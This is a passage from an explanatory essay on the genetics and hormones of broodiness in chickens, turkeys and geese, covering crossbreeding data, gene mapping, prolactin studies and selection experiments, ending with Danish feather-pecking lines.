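The last of these matings is a backcross, in which an F1 bird mates with a bird of one of the parent breeds. Romanov and colleagues made all three and compared the results with the Z-linked predictions and those for a single dominant gene on an ordinary chromosome. One copy of a dominant gene is enough to have an effect, so under that hypothesis the two F1 crosses should be alike. The corrected table in *Erratum to “Genetic Control of Incubation Behavior in the Domestic Hen”* (2003) gives the counts.

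| Father | Mother | Predicted, gene on Z | Predicted, one dominant gene elsewhere | Hens that incubated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Leghorn | Bantam | 0% | 78.6% | 45 of 73 (61.6%) |
| Bantam | White Leghorn | 78.6% | 78.6% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| F1 | White Leghorn | 39.3% | 39.3% | 6 of 103 (5.8%) |

The first row is enough to reject the Z-linked gene, because 45 hens sat that should have been unable to. The two F1 crosses also differ by only about five percentage points, and in the wrong direction for the hypothesis. But with 37 hens in the smaller group, the margin of error on that difference is about 20 points either way, so a minor gene on the Z could have gone undetected. Mead and Curnow's 1983 reanalysis of Saeki's data agrees with this result. Punnett and Bailey had found similar evidence in 1920, when the F1 hens from their Leghorn and Langshan crosses went broody whichever breed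 the father came from.

A single dominant gene elsewhere in the genome also fits the data poorly. It would produce too many broody hens in every row, including about 40 in the backcross, where there were 6.

### A promoting gene and an inhibiting gene

Romanov and colleagues explained the low numbers by proposing at least two dominant genes on non-sex chromosomes, one that causes incubation and one that inhibits it with equal influence. If P is the promoting version, I is the inhibiting version, and small letters mark versions that do nothing, Bantams would be PPii and White Leghorns ppII. Every F1 hen would then be PpIi, with one copy of P and one of I, which is consistent with F1 hens sitting less often than Bantams. The combined F1 rate was 66 of 110, or 60%.

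The backcross provides a test that did not go into forming that explanation of the F1. The Leghorn mother always passes on p and I. The F1 father passes on one of four combinations, each a quarter of the time:

- P and i, which gives a PpIi daughter, the same as an F1 hen, with a 60% chance of sitting.
- P and I, which gives PpII, with one promoter against two inhibitors.
- p and i, or p and I, which give daughters with no promoter at all, and these should not sit.

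If two inhibitors completely suppress the effect of one promoter, the expected rate is a quarter of 60%, or 15%, which is about 15 of the 103 hens. If the second inhibitor adds nothing to the first, PpII hens sit as often as PpIi hens, and the expected rate is 30%, or 31 hens. Only 6 sat. If the true F1 rate is 60%, even the lower prediction would produce 6 or fewer sitters only about once in 300 experiments of this size. The two-gene version therefore does much better than a single gene but still predicts too many sitters. Romanov and colleagues proposed "at least two" genes, which allows for more.

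A model with more genes fits the data better. If a backcross hen sits at the F1 rate only when she has inherited the Bantam version of three separate genes, the expected rate is 60% ÷ 8 = 7.5%, or about 8 hens. With four genes it is about 4 hens. The data can't show whether three or four genes are involved, or whether hens sit because they have genes that promote incubation or because they lack genes that inhibit it.

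The same counts give a better estimate of how far Leghorns are from sitting. On the liability model, the F1 average is about 0.25 standard deviations above the cut-off (60% sit) and the backcross average is about 1.57 below it (5.8% sit). On average, a backcross hen is like an F1 hen at half of her genes and like a Leghorn at the other half. If the genes don't interact, the backcross average should therefore be midway between the F1 and Leghorn averages, which puts the Leghorn average about 3.4 standard deviations below the cut-off. At that distance, 3 or 4 hens in 10,000 would go broody. The calculation is rough because it assumes that hens vary equally in all three groups and that genes don't interact, whereas inhibitors are a kind of interaction. But it suggests a rate far below the 10% that a sample of 28 Leghorns could just about exclude by itself.

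### The Silkie cross

Basheer and colleagues crossed Leghorns with a broodier breed, the Silkie. They mated three Leghorn cocks with eight Silkie hens, and two Silkie cocks with ten Leghorn hens. In the F1 generation, 97% of hens incubated, compared with 90.5% of pure Silkies. They then mated four F1 cocks with 20 F1 hens to produce the F2. Among the F2 hens, 46% incubated fully, 28% were partly broody and 26% showed no broodiness.

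The 97% figure is hard to reconcile with a strong dominant inhibitor in the White Leghorn, because every F1 hen should have inherited it, yet almost all of them sat. Silkies could have stronger genes promoting broodiness than Bantams, since the two breeds may be broody for different genetic reasons. But the inhibitor would then matter only in crosses with some breeds.

If broodiness depended on a single dominant gene from the Silkie, about three quarters of F2 hens would carry at least one copy, and about 73% should have sat. If two genes were both needed, the figure would be 9/16 × 97% ≈ 55%, and if three were needed, about 41%. The observed 46% is between the last two. Hens with full or partial signs together make up 74%, which fits a single gene, but that gene alone would not explain why more than a third of those hens clucked or raised their feathers without settling on the eggs. It seems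 more natural to read the partial hens as evidence that broodiness comes in degrees and that several genes contribute to it.

An earlier cross between Silkies and Brown Leghorns gave a different result. Punnett and Bailey reported that all the F1 hens were markedly broody and that all but one of the twenty-odd F2 pullets became broody. They thought either of two genes alone might be enough to make a hen broody. Brown Leghorns may have kept more of the genes for sitting than the Roslin White Leghorns, even though purebred hens of both kinds rarely or never sat.

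### What the mapping found

An F2 hen inherits a mixture of Silkie and Leghorn chromosome segments. At any place in her genome, she may have two Leghorn copies, two Silkie copies or one of each. If hens with two Silkie copies at a particular place in the genome sit more often than hens with two Leghorn copies there, a nearby gene probably affects incubation. Basheer and colleagues tested 276 F2 hens this way, first with 90 genetic markers and then with about 250 more.

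When researchers test hundreds of points in the genome, some will appear to matter by chance. Basheer and colleagues therefore shuffled the data thousands of times to find out how strong an association chance alone would produce anywhere in the genome. Only one region, on chromosome 8, passed that threshold. It affected whether a hen began to incubate early, between 25 and 30 weeks of age. About 21% of hens with two Silkie copies did so, compared with 9% of those with two Leghorn copies and 7% of those with one of each. Only 35 hens in the F2 had started by then, so these percentages are based on few birds.

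For incubation over the full test period, the strongest region was on chromosome 5, with a score of 7.84, just short of the required 8.1. The other regions passed only a weaker standard, which is applied to one chromosome at a time and is expected to produce about one false region per genome scan. The averages below are for incubation scored from 1 (full incubation) to 3 (none).

| Region | Two Leghorn copies | One of each | Two Silkie copies |
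|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 5 | 1.70 | 1.97 | 1.62 |
| Chromosome 1 | 1.89 | 1.82 | 1.37 |
| Chromosome 18 | 1.74 | 1.91 | 1.98 |
| Chromosome 19 | 1.89 | 1.65 | 1.91 |
| Linkage group E22C19W28 | 1.56 | 1.94 | 1.96 |

(A linkage group is a set of markers that are inherited together but that geneticists had not yet assigned to a numbered chromosome.)

The chromosome 1 result is what we would expect if Leghorns had lost a gene that promotes sitting. Hens with two Silkie copies sat more, by about 26% of the difference between the breeds. One passage of the paper attributes the version that promotes sitting to the Leghorn, but the averages and the discussion both indicate that it comes from the Silkie. The 26% is probably too high, because small mapping studies tend to overestimate the effects of the regions they detect.

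Hens with two *Leghorn* copies of the region on chromosome 18 or the one in the linkage group sat more. Because laying has to come before incubation, a hen that stays in lay for longer has more chances to encounter a full nest and warm weather while her hormones are right. A Leghorn gene for persistent laying could therefore make a crossbred hen more likely to go broody, provided that she also has Silkie genes for responding to the eggs. Basheer and colleagues suggest that this is also why F1 hens sat slightly more often than pure Silkies. They note in support that these regions had no detectable effect on early incubation, when persistence in laying has had little time to matter. They could not record which hen laid which egg, so they could not check whether hens with the Leghorn versions laid more.

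If they are right, White Leghorns are in one respect better prepared for incubation than Silkies are. They just never take the next step.

### The thyroid genes

The region on chromosome 5 has attracted interest because it contains *TSHR* and *DIO2*, which help a bird's brain respond to day length. *TSHR* encodes the receptor for thyroid-stimulating hormone, and *DIO2* encodes an enzyme that makes T3, an active thyroid hormone. Long days raise the activity of *TSHR* at the base of the brain, which increases the activity of *DIO2*, and the extra T3 is thought to trigger breeding.

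The same region contains the strongest known selective sweep in domestic chickens. In a sweep, one version of a gene spreads so quickly through a population that the DNA on either side spreads with it, leaving an unusually uniform stretch of chromosome. Ancient DNA studies suggest that this sweep may be only about 500 years old, and Basheer and colleagues point out that it could coincide with the spread of artificial incubation in Renaissance Europe. They also found that the chromosome 8 region contains another thyroid-related gene, *DIO1*, and earlier studies had linked parts of chromosomes 1 and 8 to thyroid hormone levels.

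There are good reasons to doubt that *TSHR* is the gene that stopped Leghorns from sitting. Silkies also show the sweep, and they do not differ from White Leghorns at the *TSHR* mutation that geneticists had identified as its likely target. A variant that both breeds share cannot explain why only one of them sits. In the F2, hens with two Leghorn copies of the region scored almost the same as hens with two Silkie copies. Hens with one of each sat least, which is odd because the F1 hens would also have had one of each, and 97% of them sat. The region also probably contains hundreds of genes, since Basheer and colleagues could place the effect only within a long stretch of the chromosome. The thyroid system may well have changed how long hens stay in lay, but its part in the loss of sitting is a guess. Basheer and colleagues say that the pattern does not explain why thyroid hormones should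 matter for incubation.

A second mapping study found different regions. Johnsson, Jonsson and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Trait Locus and Genetical Genomics Analysis Identifies Putatively Causal Genes*, used 232 hens descended from one red junglefowl cock and three White Leghorn hens, after eight generations of interbreeding. They counted each hen's eggs for two weeks while collecting them daily, then for ten days while leaving them with her along with two dummy eggs. A broody hen should lay fewer eggs when she can keep them, so they used the drop in laying as a measure of brooding. The drop mapped to chromosomes 4, 9 and 13.

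The studies may disagree because of how broodiness was measured. Ten days is a short time for a hen to go broody, given that the crossbred hens at Roslin took at least 61 days, and a hen can lay fewer eggs for other reasons. Johnsson and colleagues also left out 55 hens that laid nothing in the second trial, the hens in which a pause in laying would have been most complete. Both studies could also be right, if junglefowl and Silkies differ from Leghorns at different genes.

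Researchers have also proposed genes by comparing DNA. Wada, Nakamuta and colleagues (2008) describe 24 extra DNA letters that White Leghorns have and red junglefowl lack, in the part of the prolactin gene that controls how active it is. *Artificial selection footprints in indigenous and commercial chicken genomes*, a 2024 study, suggests two other genes, *NOCT* and *MGARP*, as candidates for further experiments. The prolactin gene is the more obvious candidate, but it is on chromosome 2, where Basheer and colleagues found no effect on incubation, although with 276 hens they could have missed a small one.

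### Giving hens prolactin

Riddle, Bates and Lahr injected laying hens with the hormone prolactin and reported the results in *Prolactin induces broodiness in fowl* (1935). According to Byerly and Burrows, who summarised the results a year later, hens of broody breeds went broody, but hens of non-broody breeds became only partly broody and usually clucked without nesting.

In the same experiments, cocks of a *broody* breed also clucked without sitting. Such cocks can father broody daughters, so a bird can carry the genes for full broodiness and still only cluck. The non-broody hens' partial response therefore doesn't show that they had kept the circuits for clucking and lost those for sitting. The dose may also have been too small. *The Potential Broody Intensity of Native Chicks in Taiwan* (Ma, 1966) reports a finding by Andrew Nalbandov and colleagues that cocks go broody if they get enough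 prolactin, and that the amount they need depends on how broody their genetic background is. In Ma's own small experiment, with five young cocks and five pullets, the cocks needed more prolactin than the pullets, and the pullets varied greatly.

Nalbandov's result is what one would expect if breeding had raised the threshold for broodiness. Cocks don't normally incubate, so Yamashina (1952) used prolactin to sort Plymouth Rock cocks into broody and non-broody types before mating them. Four daughters of a non-broody cock and a non-broody hen showed no broodiness, as expected, but he had too few daughters to draw a firm conclusion.

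Byerly and Burrows also tested how much prolactin non-broody hens have. They used their pigeon-crop test again, scoring how much the gland grew, but this time all the donor hens were laying. Pituitaries from 21 hens that had gone broody the year before scored 3.0 on average, while those from 21 hens of presumed non-broody stock, including White Leghorns, scored 1.2. In nine pigeons, they put one pituitary of each type on opposite sides. The pituitary from broody stock had the stronger effect in eight pigeons, and the effects were equal in the ninth.

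The two kinds of hen therefore differed before either had begun to sit. The difference in scores doesn't give a ratio of hormone levels, because the scores were judged by eye and the amount of prolactin stored in a pituitary is not the amount in the blood. Still, the pituitaries of the non-broody stock clearly contained some prolactin.

Later experiments with prolactin gave inconsistent results. H. Opel reported in 1971 that prolactin implants in the brain induced incubation in hens, but in 1980 he and J. A. Proudman reported that mammalian prolactin had failed to induce it in chickens and turkeys. This failure cast some doubt on the 1935 result. In 1988, Peter Sharp and colleagues induced incubation in Bantam hens by injecting sheep prolactin. Mammalian prolactin can evidently work in chickens, so the 1980 failure was probably due to the dose, the state of the hens or their housing. Sharp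 used a broody breed, so his result does not show that the same treatment would make a White Leghorn sit.

The Leghorn's prolactin system seems to function. Ohkubo and colleagues found in 1998 that White Leghorns and Bantams make similar amounts of the prolactin receptor's messenger RNA, the working copy of the gene, in the same tissues. In cultured cells, the Leghorn receptor passes on prolactin's signal normally. Leghorn prolactin stimulates a pigeon's crop about as well as turkey prolactin does. The Leghorn's pituitary still releases prolactin in response to vasoactive intestinal peptide, the brain's signal to do so.

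### Hens that adopt chicks

Caring for chicks is a different behaviour from incubating eggs, and it occurs under different hormonal conditions because prolactin falls when the chicks arrive. A hen could therefore lose one behaviour and keep the other. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Marie-Annick Richard-Yris, Gérard Leboucher and their colleagues in France gave chicks to hens that had not hatched any, and found that most of the hens mothered them.

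In *Effects of Exposure to Chicks on Maternal Behaviour in Domestic Chickens*, Richard-Yris and Leboucher (1987) found that hens that received chicks underneath them at night had mostly accepted them by morning. Hens that met the chicks in daylight avoided or attacked them at first, and took about a day to accept them. In *Influence of age of chicks on maternal behaviour in domestic hens*, Richard-Yris and Leboucher (1987) found that hens brooded one- or two-day-old chicks far more than older ones, and that every hen could respond to newly hatched chicks, whatever her previous experience.

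The chicks changed the hens' bodies as well as their behaviour. In *Hormones and maternal behaviour in domestic hens*, ten hens with no maternal experience lived with newly hatched chicks. After 13 days, their steroid hormone levels had dropped sharply and they had almost stopped laying. *Induction of Maternal-Behavior and Some Hormonal and Physiological Correlates* reports a similar pause in laying. It also reports that hens in full lay took longer to become maternal than hens that were not laying.

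It is nearly right to say that individual hens that never incubate eggs still have a complete set of maternal behaviour. In *Maternal behaviour in domestic hens*, Leboucher, Richard-Yris and colleagues (1991) gave chicks to ten hens that had incubated and mothered a brood and to ten that had done neither. All 20 became maternal, and experience made no difference. *Tendency to Display Spontaneous Incubation Does Not Affect Maternal Responsiveness* likewise found no difference between hens that had incubated briefly during the laying period and hens that had not.

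But the hens in both of those experiments belonged to the Vedette JV15 strain, in which some hens incubate spontaneously. A Vedette that has not incubated may be just below the threshold for doing so, with much the same genes as a sister that has. She is a poor substitute for a White Leghorn, whose whole breed has shifted away from broodiness. None of these experiments clearly involved White Leghorns, so we don't know whether a Leghorn hen would adopt a chick put under her at night, though it would be inexpensive to test.

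### How much of the machinery survives

Romanov (2001), in *Genetics of Broodiness in Poultry*, describes the loss of incubation in White Leghorns as almost complete and attributes it to selection that picked up natural mutations. The crosses support the view that the change is genetic and involves several genes. They are less informative about what remains in the Leghorn, because an F1 hen also has a Silkie or Bantam copy of every gene on her non-sex chromosomes. If the Leghorn copy of an essential gene is broken, the other copy may compensate. The fact that 97% of F1 hens sat therefore shows that Leghorn genes do little to prevent incubation in a hen that also has a full set of Silkie genes, but not that Leghorn genes could produce it alone.

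The physiology is better evidence on that point. A White Leghorn has the active ovary that incubation depends on, a pituitary that releases prolactin on the right signal, and working receptors. The change is more likely to be in the brain, either in how strongly a nest of eggs triggers prolactin release or in how the hen responds once prolactin rises. The pituitaries that Byerly and Burrows studied point to a weaker supply of prolactin. But the hens that clucked without nesting suggest that low supply was not the only cause, unless they needed a bigger dose.

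That leaves two of the conditions described at the start. The threshold for sitting may have risen so far that no nest on a farm would trigger it, or the motivation to sit may have gone while some of its hormonal and vocal parts remain. The first seems somewhat more likely, because every part of the hormone system that researchers have checked in Leghorns works, and because in cocks a larger dose could make up for less broody genes. Researchers could test this by giving laying White Leghorns a nest of eggs and increasing doses of chicken prolactin, with Bantams for comparison. If some of the Leghorns settled on the eggs and defended them, the capacity to sit would still be there. If they only clucked, even at doses well above what the Bantams needed, the case that the motivation has gone would be much stronger.

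## Turkeys and chicken breeds that still go broody

If selection for egg production is enough to eliminate incubation, the behaviour should be disappearing from other poultry too. Breeding companies have selected turkeys for egg number as well as growth, yet many turkey hens still go broody. Chickens range from red junglefowl, in which every hen reportedly incubates, to White Leghorns, which rarely do. These populations differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can more easily weaken some explanations than prove one.

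### Broody turkeys on farms

A wild turkey lays 10 to 15 eggs in spring and then sits on them until they hatch, according to *Early detection for effective broody control* by Norci, a specialist at the breeding company Aviagen Turkeys. Many farmed turkeys still try to do the same. Up to 20–30% of breeder hens in modern strains show broodiness, according to Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) in *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority. The first signs usually come three to four weeks after a hen starts laying, and her egg production then drops. She stays on the nest for long periods, and hisses, raises her feathers and pecks when somebody approaches.

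The 20–30% figure comes from Brière, Etourneau and colleagues (2010), who gave it as background in *Modelling broodiness in reproductive turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo)*. In their own study, 16% of 3,360 hens from a heavy commercial strain and 12% of 4,200 from a medium one went broody. Between 17% and 23% of the hens that went broody once did so again. Guémené and Williams (1994), however, classed 33% of the turkeys in their experiment as broody. It therefore seems safer to treat 20–30% as the upper part of a range than as a typical rate.

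Staff find broody hens by inspecting the nests or by using a net or curtain. About an hour after the last egg collection, they lower the net or curtain two or three metres in front of the nest boxes, separating any hens still there from the rest of the flock. By morning some of these hens have left the nests, and staff return them to the main pen. Those still sitting are probably broody, so staff mark them with spray and move them to a broody pen.

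The broody pen removes much of what encourages incubation. It is usually in the coolest part of the house and has brighter light than the laying pens. If staff catch a hen early, three or four days there typically reverse her broodiness. Hens that go broody after 18 to 20 weeks of lay tend not to resume laying before the 27-week cycle ends. Farms also try to prevent broodiness with nest boxes that admit one hen at a time and then push her off.

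Hubbard recommends a similar treatment for the parents of meat chickens, with broody hens spending five to seven days in a pen with food and water, or a period in a cage. It also describes keeping hens without food or water for 36 to 48 hours. It says that with good management, no more than 0.2–0.3% of hens should be broody after a few weeks. This is a breeding company's target and depends on the treatment as well as the hens' genes, so it can't be compared with the turkey figures as a measure of how broody the birds are.

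### What interruption does to the hen

Nielsen and colleagues are concerned about the welfare effects of preventing broodiness, but do not regard broodiness itself as a welfare problem. They reason that forcing a broody hen off the nest will frustrate her because she is motivated to incubate. Putting her in a broody pen may add to the problem, because the pen mixes unfamiliar hens, which could lead to pecking and wounds.

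The reasoning is strong for a hen that is already broody. Unlike a hen that has met no stimulus on the farm strong enough to make her broody, she has undergone hormonal changes and defends her nest. But there is little direct evidence. Most research on broodiness in turkeys has been about egg production, and Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct data on aggression or injuries in broody pens. It would help to know how hard a broody turkey will work to get back to her nest, and for how many days after staff remove her. If she stops trying within the three or four days that it takes to reverse broodiness, her frustration may be real but short.

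A hen left to sit also eats little and loses weight. In *Integrated Multi-Omics Analysis Reveals Molecular Features Associated with Energy Metabolism Adaptations*, Haji, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that broody hens of the Taihe silky fowl, a Chinese chicken breed, ate 21.8 grams of feed a day, compared with 67.0 grams for laying hens, and after 30 days they weighed 6.8% less. Eating little is a normal part of incubation and doesn't imply that the hen is suffering. But incubation normally ends when the eggs hatch, after about 21 days, and on a farm that collects the eggs, she may go on eating little for longer because no chicks hatch.

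The welfare argument for breeding against broodiness is that a hen that never becomes broody would avoid both the interruption and the fast. This argument holds only if the hen loses the motivation to sit as well as the behaviour.

### Chickens from junglefowl to Leghorns

*The GTPase Activating Rap/RanGAP Domain-Like 1 Gene Is Associated with Chicken Reproductive* (Shen, Zeng and colleagues, 2012) has the widest comparison among chickens. The last column below converts its percentages to the liability scale, on which a hen goes broody if her liability is above a cut-off. The Leghorn's position comes from the crosses with Bantams, because a rate of zero can't be converted to a position on the scale.

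| Population | Hens that go broody | Average liability, in standard deviations from the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Red junglefowl | 100% | Above it, by an unknown distance |
| Xinghua | 70–80% | 0.5 to 0.8 above |
| Ningdu Sanhuang | 50–60% | 0 to 0.3 above |
| Baier Huang | 10–15% | 1.0 to 1.3 below |
| White Leghorn | None | About 3.4 below |

Three in four Xinghua hens go broody, compared with one in eight Baier Huang hens and almost no Leghorns. On the liability scale, which measures the underlying tendency to go broody, Baier Huang hens are less than halfway from Xinghua to Leghorn, even though their percentage is close to that of Leghorns. Reducing broodiness from one hen in eight to almost none may therefore take more genetic change than reducing it from three in four to one in eight. This assumes that liability varies equally in all the breeds, and the Leghorn estimate is rough, but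 for any trait with a cut-off, a small change in percentage can require a large genetic change.

Shen and colleagues mention these rates while describing their birds, but give no counts or housing conditions, and housing can change the rate a great deal. *An exploratory study on differences in maternal care between two ecotypes* reports that only 10 of 30 Nigerian native hens of one type and 5 of 30 of another went broody during seven months in intensive housing. The second type came from Fulani villagers who let their birds range, and the researchers suspected that these hens needed longer to get used to the station, so their low rate could easily be mistaken for the result of selection.

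Breeds also differ in how often a hen goes broody. Wuding hens, a native breed from Yunnan, go broody four to six times a year, according to *PRSS23 Promotes Ovarian Follicular Atresia in Wuding Chickens by Coordinately Suppressing Steroidogenesis* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). If each cycle lasted three weeks, a hen would spend 12 to 18 weeks of the year sitting. The paper gives the figure as background to a study of the ovary, so it reflects the breed's reputation more than measurements of a flock.

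Some of the most useful variation in broodiness is within a single breed. Shen and colleagues compared the ten highest and ten lowest egg layers up to 300 days of age in a commercial breeding population of Ningdu Sanhuang chickens. The top ten averaged 145 eggs and had not visibly incubated, while the bottom ten averaged 66 eggs and 51 days of broodiness. Even at an egg a day, those 51 days explain at most 51 eggs of the 79-egg difference, so the low layers must also have started later, laid less often or been slow to resume laying. A breeder who kept only the top ten layers would have chosen non-broody hens without checking for broodiness.

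### Selecting turkeys for eggs

Anthony, Emmerson and Nestor (1991), in *Genetics of growth and reproduction in the turkey*, describe a line of turkeys that Ohio researchers selected for 28 generations on the number of eggs a hen laid in 180 days. The number of broody spells and the total days lost to them both fell. In the unselected control line, from which the selected line had come, more hens went broody over time, and they stayed broody for longer. If worsening conditions caused that increase, they probably affected the selected line as well, in which case its genetic change was larger than it appears from the raw figures.

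The selected hens still went broody, however. Anthony and colleagues report that these hens' broody spells lasted as long as those of the control hens, which would mean that selection had made broodiness rarer but not milder. A raised threshold for going broody would have this effect. But they also report that spells became shorter over the generations in the selected line, so the evidence is mixed.

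Nestor, Noble and colleagues (1996) reported in *Direct and correlated responses to long-term selection for increased body weight* that days lost to broodiness were still lower after 34 generations than before selection. The realised heritability of 180-day egg number was 0.34 over 17 generations, and the response showed no consistent sign of levelling off.

None of this involved choosing hens because they did not sit. Turkey breeders commonly select on egg number and leave broodiness out of their calculations. One might expect this to be a slow way of reducing broodiness, but the figures in Emamgholi-Begli, Wood and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic parameters for clutch and broodiness traits in turkeys (Meleagris Gallopavo)*, suggest otherwise. They estimated heritabilities of 0.28 for egg number and 0.15 for broodiness. The genetic correlation between the two, which measures how far the same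 genes affect both traits, was −0.85. For equally intense selection, the fall in broodiness from selecting on eggs, relative to the fall from selecting on broodiness itself, is

0.85 × √(0.28 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.16

Selecting for higher egg number should therefore reduce broodiness about 16% faster than selecting directly against it. Egg number is more heritable, which more than offsets its imperfect correlation with broodiness.

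The researchers had daily egg records for more than 5,000 hens but no observations of sitting, so they measured broodiness by the average length of a hen's longer pauses between clutches. This definition builds in some of the correlation, because a hen that pauses for longer has fewer days on which to lay. A turkey that sat for hours a day and kept laying, as some of the Japanese layers did, would count as barely broody. Selection on such records could produce hens that keep laying while broody and still suffer when staff push them off the nest.

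Karl Nestor used a similar measure in 1980, counting five or more consecutive days without an egg as a broody period. Emamgholi-Begli and colleagues report that the realised heritability of total broody days was 0.31, with a standard error of 0.12. Because that figure comes from an actual response to selection, it is evidence that breeders can reduce broody days. Parents with 10 fewer broody days than the flock average should have daughters with about 3 fewer.

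### Why some populations kept it

The Ohio turkeys show that selection for eggs reduces broodiness, but may not eliminate it even after many generations. Wan and colleagues say that native Chinese breeds stay broody because they have not undergone intensive selection, which is less certain. Shen and colleagues' figures seem to fit this explanation, since Baier Huang hens lay about 180 eggs a year and the three broodier populations lay 60 to 130. But broody hens lay fewer eggs anyway, so the same pattern would appear if selection had nothing to do with it. Testing the idea would require records of how hard people selected each breed, and for how long.

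Growth is a competing breeding goal in turkeys and meat chickens. Selecting for it could preserve broodiness if genes for a large body also made hens broody, but there is little support for this. Emamgholi-Begli and colleagues found genetic correlations of only 0.07 and 0.16 between body weight and broodiness. The Ohio group also selected a line for heavy bodies. Its hens laid fewer eggs, but *Quantitative Protein Analysis of ZPB2, ZPB1 and ZPC in the Germinal Disc* attributes the drop to shorter clutches.

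The other possibility is that selecting for growth leaves breeders less scope to select for egg production. The best layers are often not the heaviest birds, so a breeder who wants both has to compromise. The genetic correlation between body weight and egg number in turkeys was about −0.3, so selection for weight also lowers egg number. *Effect of Repeated Backcrossing of an Egg Line to a Commercial Sire* (Nestor, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) reports that a commercial line bred to supply fathers was more than three times as heavy as the Ohio egg line, which gives an idea of how far the two goals have diverged. This explanation is well supported in principle, although these figures don't show how much less broody turkeys would be if breeders had ignored growth.

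Low heritability is a poor explanation for why turkeys and some chicken breeds still go broody. Heritability estimates for broodiness in turkeys run from 0.15 to 0.31, and even 0.15 would slow selection on broodiness without stopping it. Egg number is also heritable enough in both turkeys and meat chickens for selection to work. *Deciphering the mode of action and position of genetic variants* cites estimates of up to 0.36 for meat chickens.

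Interrupting broodiness may also help to preserve the trait. If staff get a broody hen laying again within days, she lays more eggs than she would if left on the nest, so her egg record is better and a breeder is more likely to keep her daughters. This is conjecture, and it depends on whether companies interrupt broodiness in the flocks from which they choose parents. Culling broody hens on ordinary farms has almost no effect on the breed, because their chicks are reared for meat.

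The last possibility is that Leghorns began with genes that other breeds lacked. Shen and colleagues linked one gene variant to higher egg numbers, and all 60 of their Leghorns carried only that version of the gene. The variant also made up 22% of the copies in red junglefowl and between 9% and 35% in the Chinese breeds, so this variant, at least, was not unique to Leghorns. It is one of many candidates, and it can't account for the differences by itself, because it was rarer in Xinghua hens than in the broodier junglefowl.

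Geese are further evidence that losing broodiness does not require a rare founder. People domesticated them twice, from the swan goose in China and the greylag goose in Europe. *Population Structure and Selection Signatures of Domestication in Geese* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports that both wild species incubate, but some domestic breeds in each group no longer do. The gene that differed most between broody and non-broody breeds was *CSMD1* in the Chinese group and *LHCGR* in the European one. This suggests that the two groups lost broodiness separately, through different genetic changes. But the study sampled only five birds from most breeds, and some European breeds have Chinese ancestry, so crossing could have carried part of the change from one group to the other.

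## The Danish and German lines selected for high and low feather pecking

Selection on feather pecking is better documented than selection against broodiness. Nobody counted broody hens while breeders were turning the Leghorn into an egg-laying breed, so researchers have to trace that change through crosses and surveys. In 1996, researchers at the Danish Institute of Agricultural Sciences began to select hens on feather pecking itself. They bred a high line to peck more and a low line to peck less, and counted the pecking as they went. The University of Hohenheim in Germany later took over the lines, which have now reached a 20th generation.

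Kjaer, Sørensen and Su (2001), in *Divergent selection on feather pecking behaviour in laying hens (Gallus gallus domesticus)*, report the first three generations of the Danish experiment and describe two smaller experiments. In one, reported in 1997, Keeling and Wilhelmson bred from the eight highest and eight lowest feather peckers among 70 brown commercial hens. Twelve offspring of the high peckers pecked feathers, compared with eight offspring of the low peckers. The difference disappeared in the next generation, but they had deliberately mated half-brothers with half-sisters, few of the eggs hatched, and they had only 15 birds left to watch. In 1999 Bessei and colleagues chose Rhode Island families with extremely high or low pecking rates and found significant differences between their offspring. The Danish experiment was the first to continue for three generations without deliberate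 inbreeding.

### Choosing the parents

The founders were White Leghorns from a control strain that researchers had bred by random mating since 1970. Nobody had selected the strain for or against pecking, so it should have kept much of its original variation. Kjaer and Sørensen had already estimated the heritability of feather pecking in White Leghorns at 0.13 when the hens were 38 weeks old and 0.35 at 69 weeks.

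The researchers filmed 123 hens at 68 weeks of age and used records from each hen and its relatives to estimate its breeding value, the genetic effect it passes to its offspring. Cocks had no pecking records, so the researchers used their sisters' records. The 30 hens and 10 cocks with the lowest breeding values became the parents of the low line, and the 30 hens and 10 cocks with the highest became the parents of the high line. Selection among males was weak in this first round because 20 of the 25 available cocks became fathers. In later generations, the researchers selected 30 of about 190 to 260 hens and eight of 50 to 60 cocks in each line.

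Chicks from both lines grew up together in floor pens. At 18 weeks the pullets moved to cages, four birds of the same line to a cage. For the pecking test, the researchers put them in 2 by 4 metre floor pens, each with about 10 hens from each line. The hens had 7 to 12 days to settle in before the researchers filmed them for three hours. Because the lines shared pens, differences between pens in light, feed or temperature could not have caused a difference between the lines.

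The researchers selected on bouts per hour rather than pecks per hour because gentle pecks, unlike severe ones, do little damage and tend to come in long series. Suppose one hen nibbles 30 times at the same bird's back, while another pulls once at the feathers of each of three birds. The first hen makes ten times as many pecks as the second but only a third as many bouts. Selecting on pecks could therefore have filled the high line with hens that peck often but do little damage. In their analysis, Kjaer and colleagues classed a bout as gentle if it contained ten or more pecks. This rule is objective, but a short series of light pecks would count as severe.

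### Results after three generations

By generation 3, when the hens were about 27 weeks old, high-line hens pecked feathers about seven times as often as low-line hens.

| Measure in generation 3 | Low line | High line |
|---|---|---|
| Bouts of feather pecking per hen per hour | 0.63 | 4.56 |
| Feather pecks per hen per hour | 2.51 | 13.9 |
| Hens seen feather pecking in three hours | 49% | 75% |
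| Bouts of aggressive pecking per hen per hour | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Plumage score (5 = almost bare, 20 = almost fully feathered) | 19.7 | 18.5 |

Selection had not eliminated the behaviour. About half of the low-line hens pecked feathers at least once in three hours, and more would presumably have done so in a longer recording.

The averages don't show that the lines differed more in how much the pecking hens pecked than in how many hens pecked. The low line's average of 0.63 bouts an hour is 1.9 bouts in three hours, or about 3.9 for each hen that pecked at all. The corresponding figure for the high line is about 18, nearly five times as high. The proportion of hens that pecked was only one and a half times as high in the high line, where a quarter of the hens did not peck any feathers during the recording.

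The low line had slightly but consistently better plumage on the neck, breast, back, wings and tail. The researchers scored the hens while they were caged with birds of their own line, so a hen's missing feathers reflected her own line's behaviour. In the mixed pens, a low-line hen could lose feathers to high-line hens. *Genomic analyses of behavior traits in laying hen lines divergently selected* (Iffland, 2021) found that when the lines shared pens in generation 15, hens of both lines received about the same number of feather pecks.

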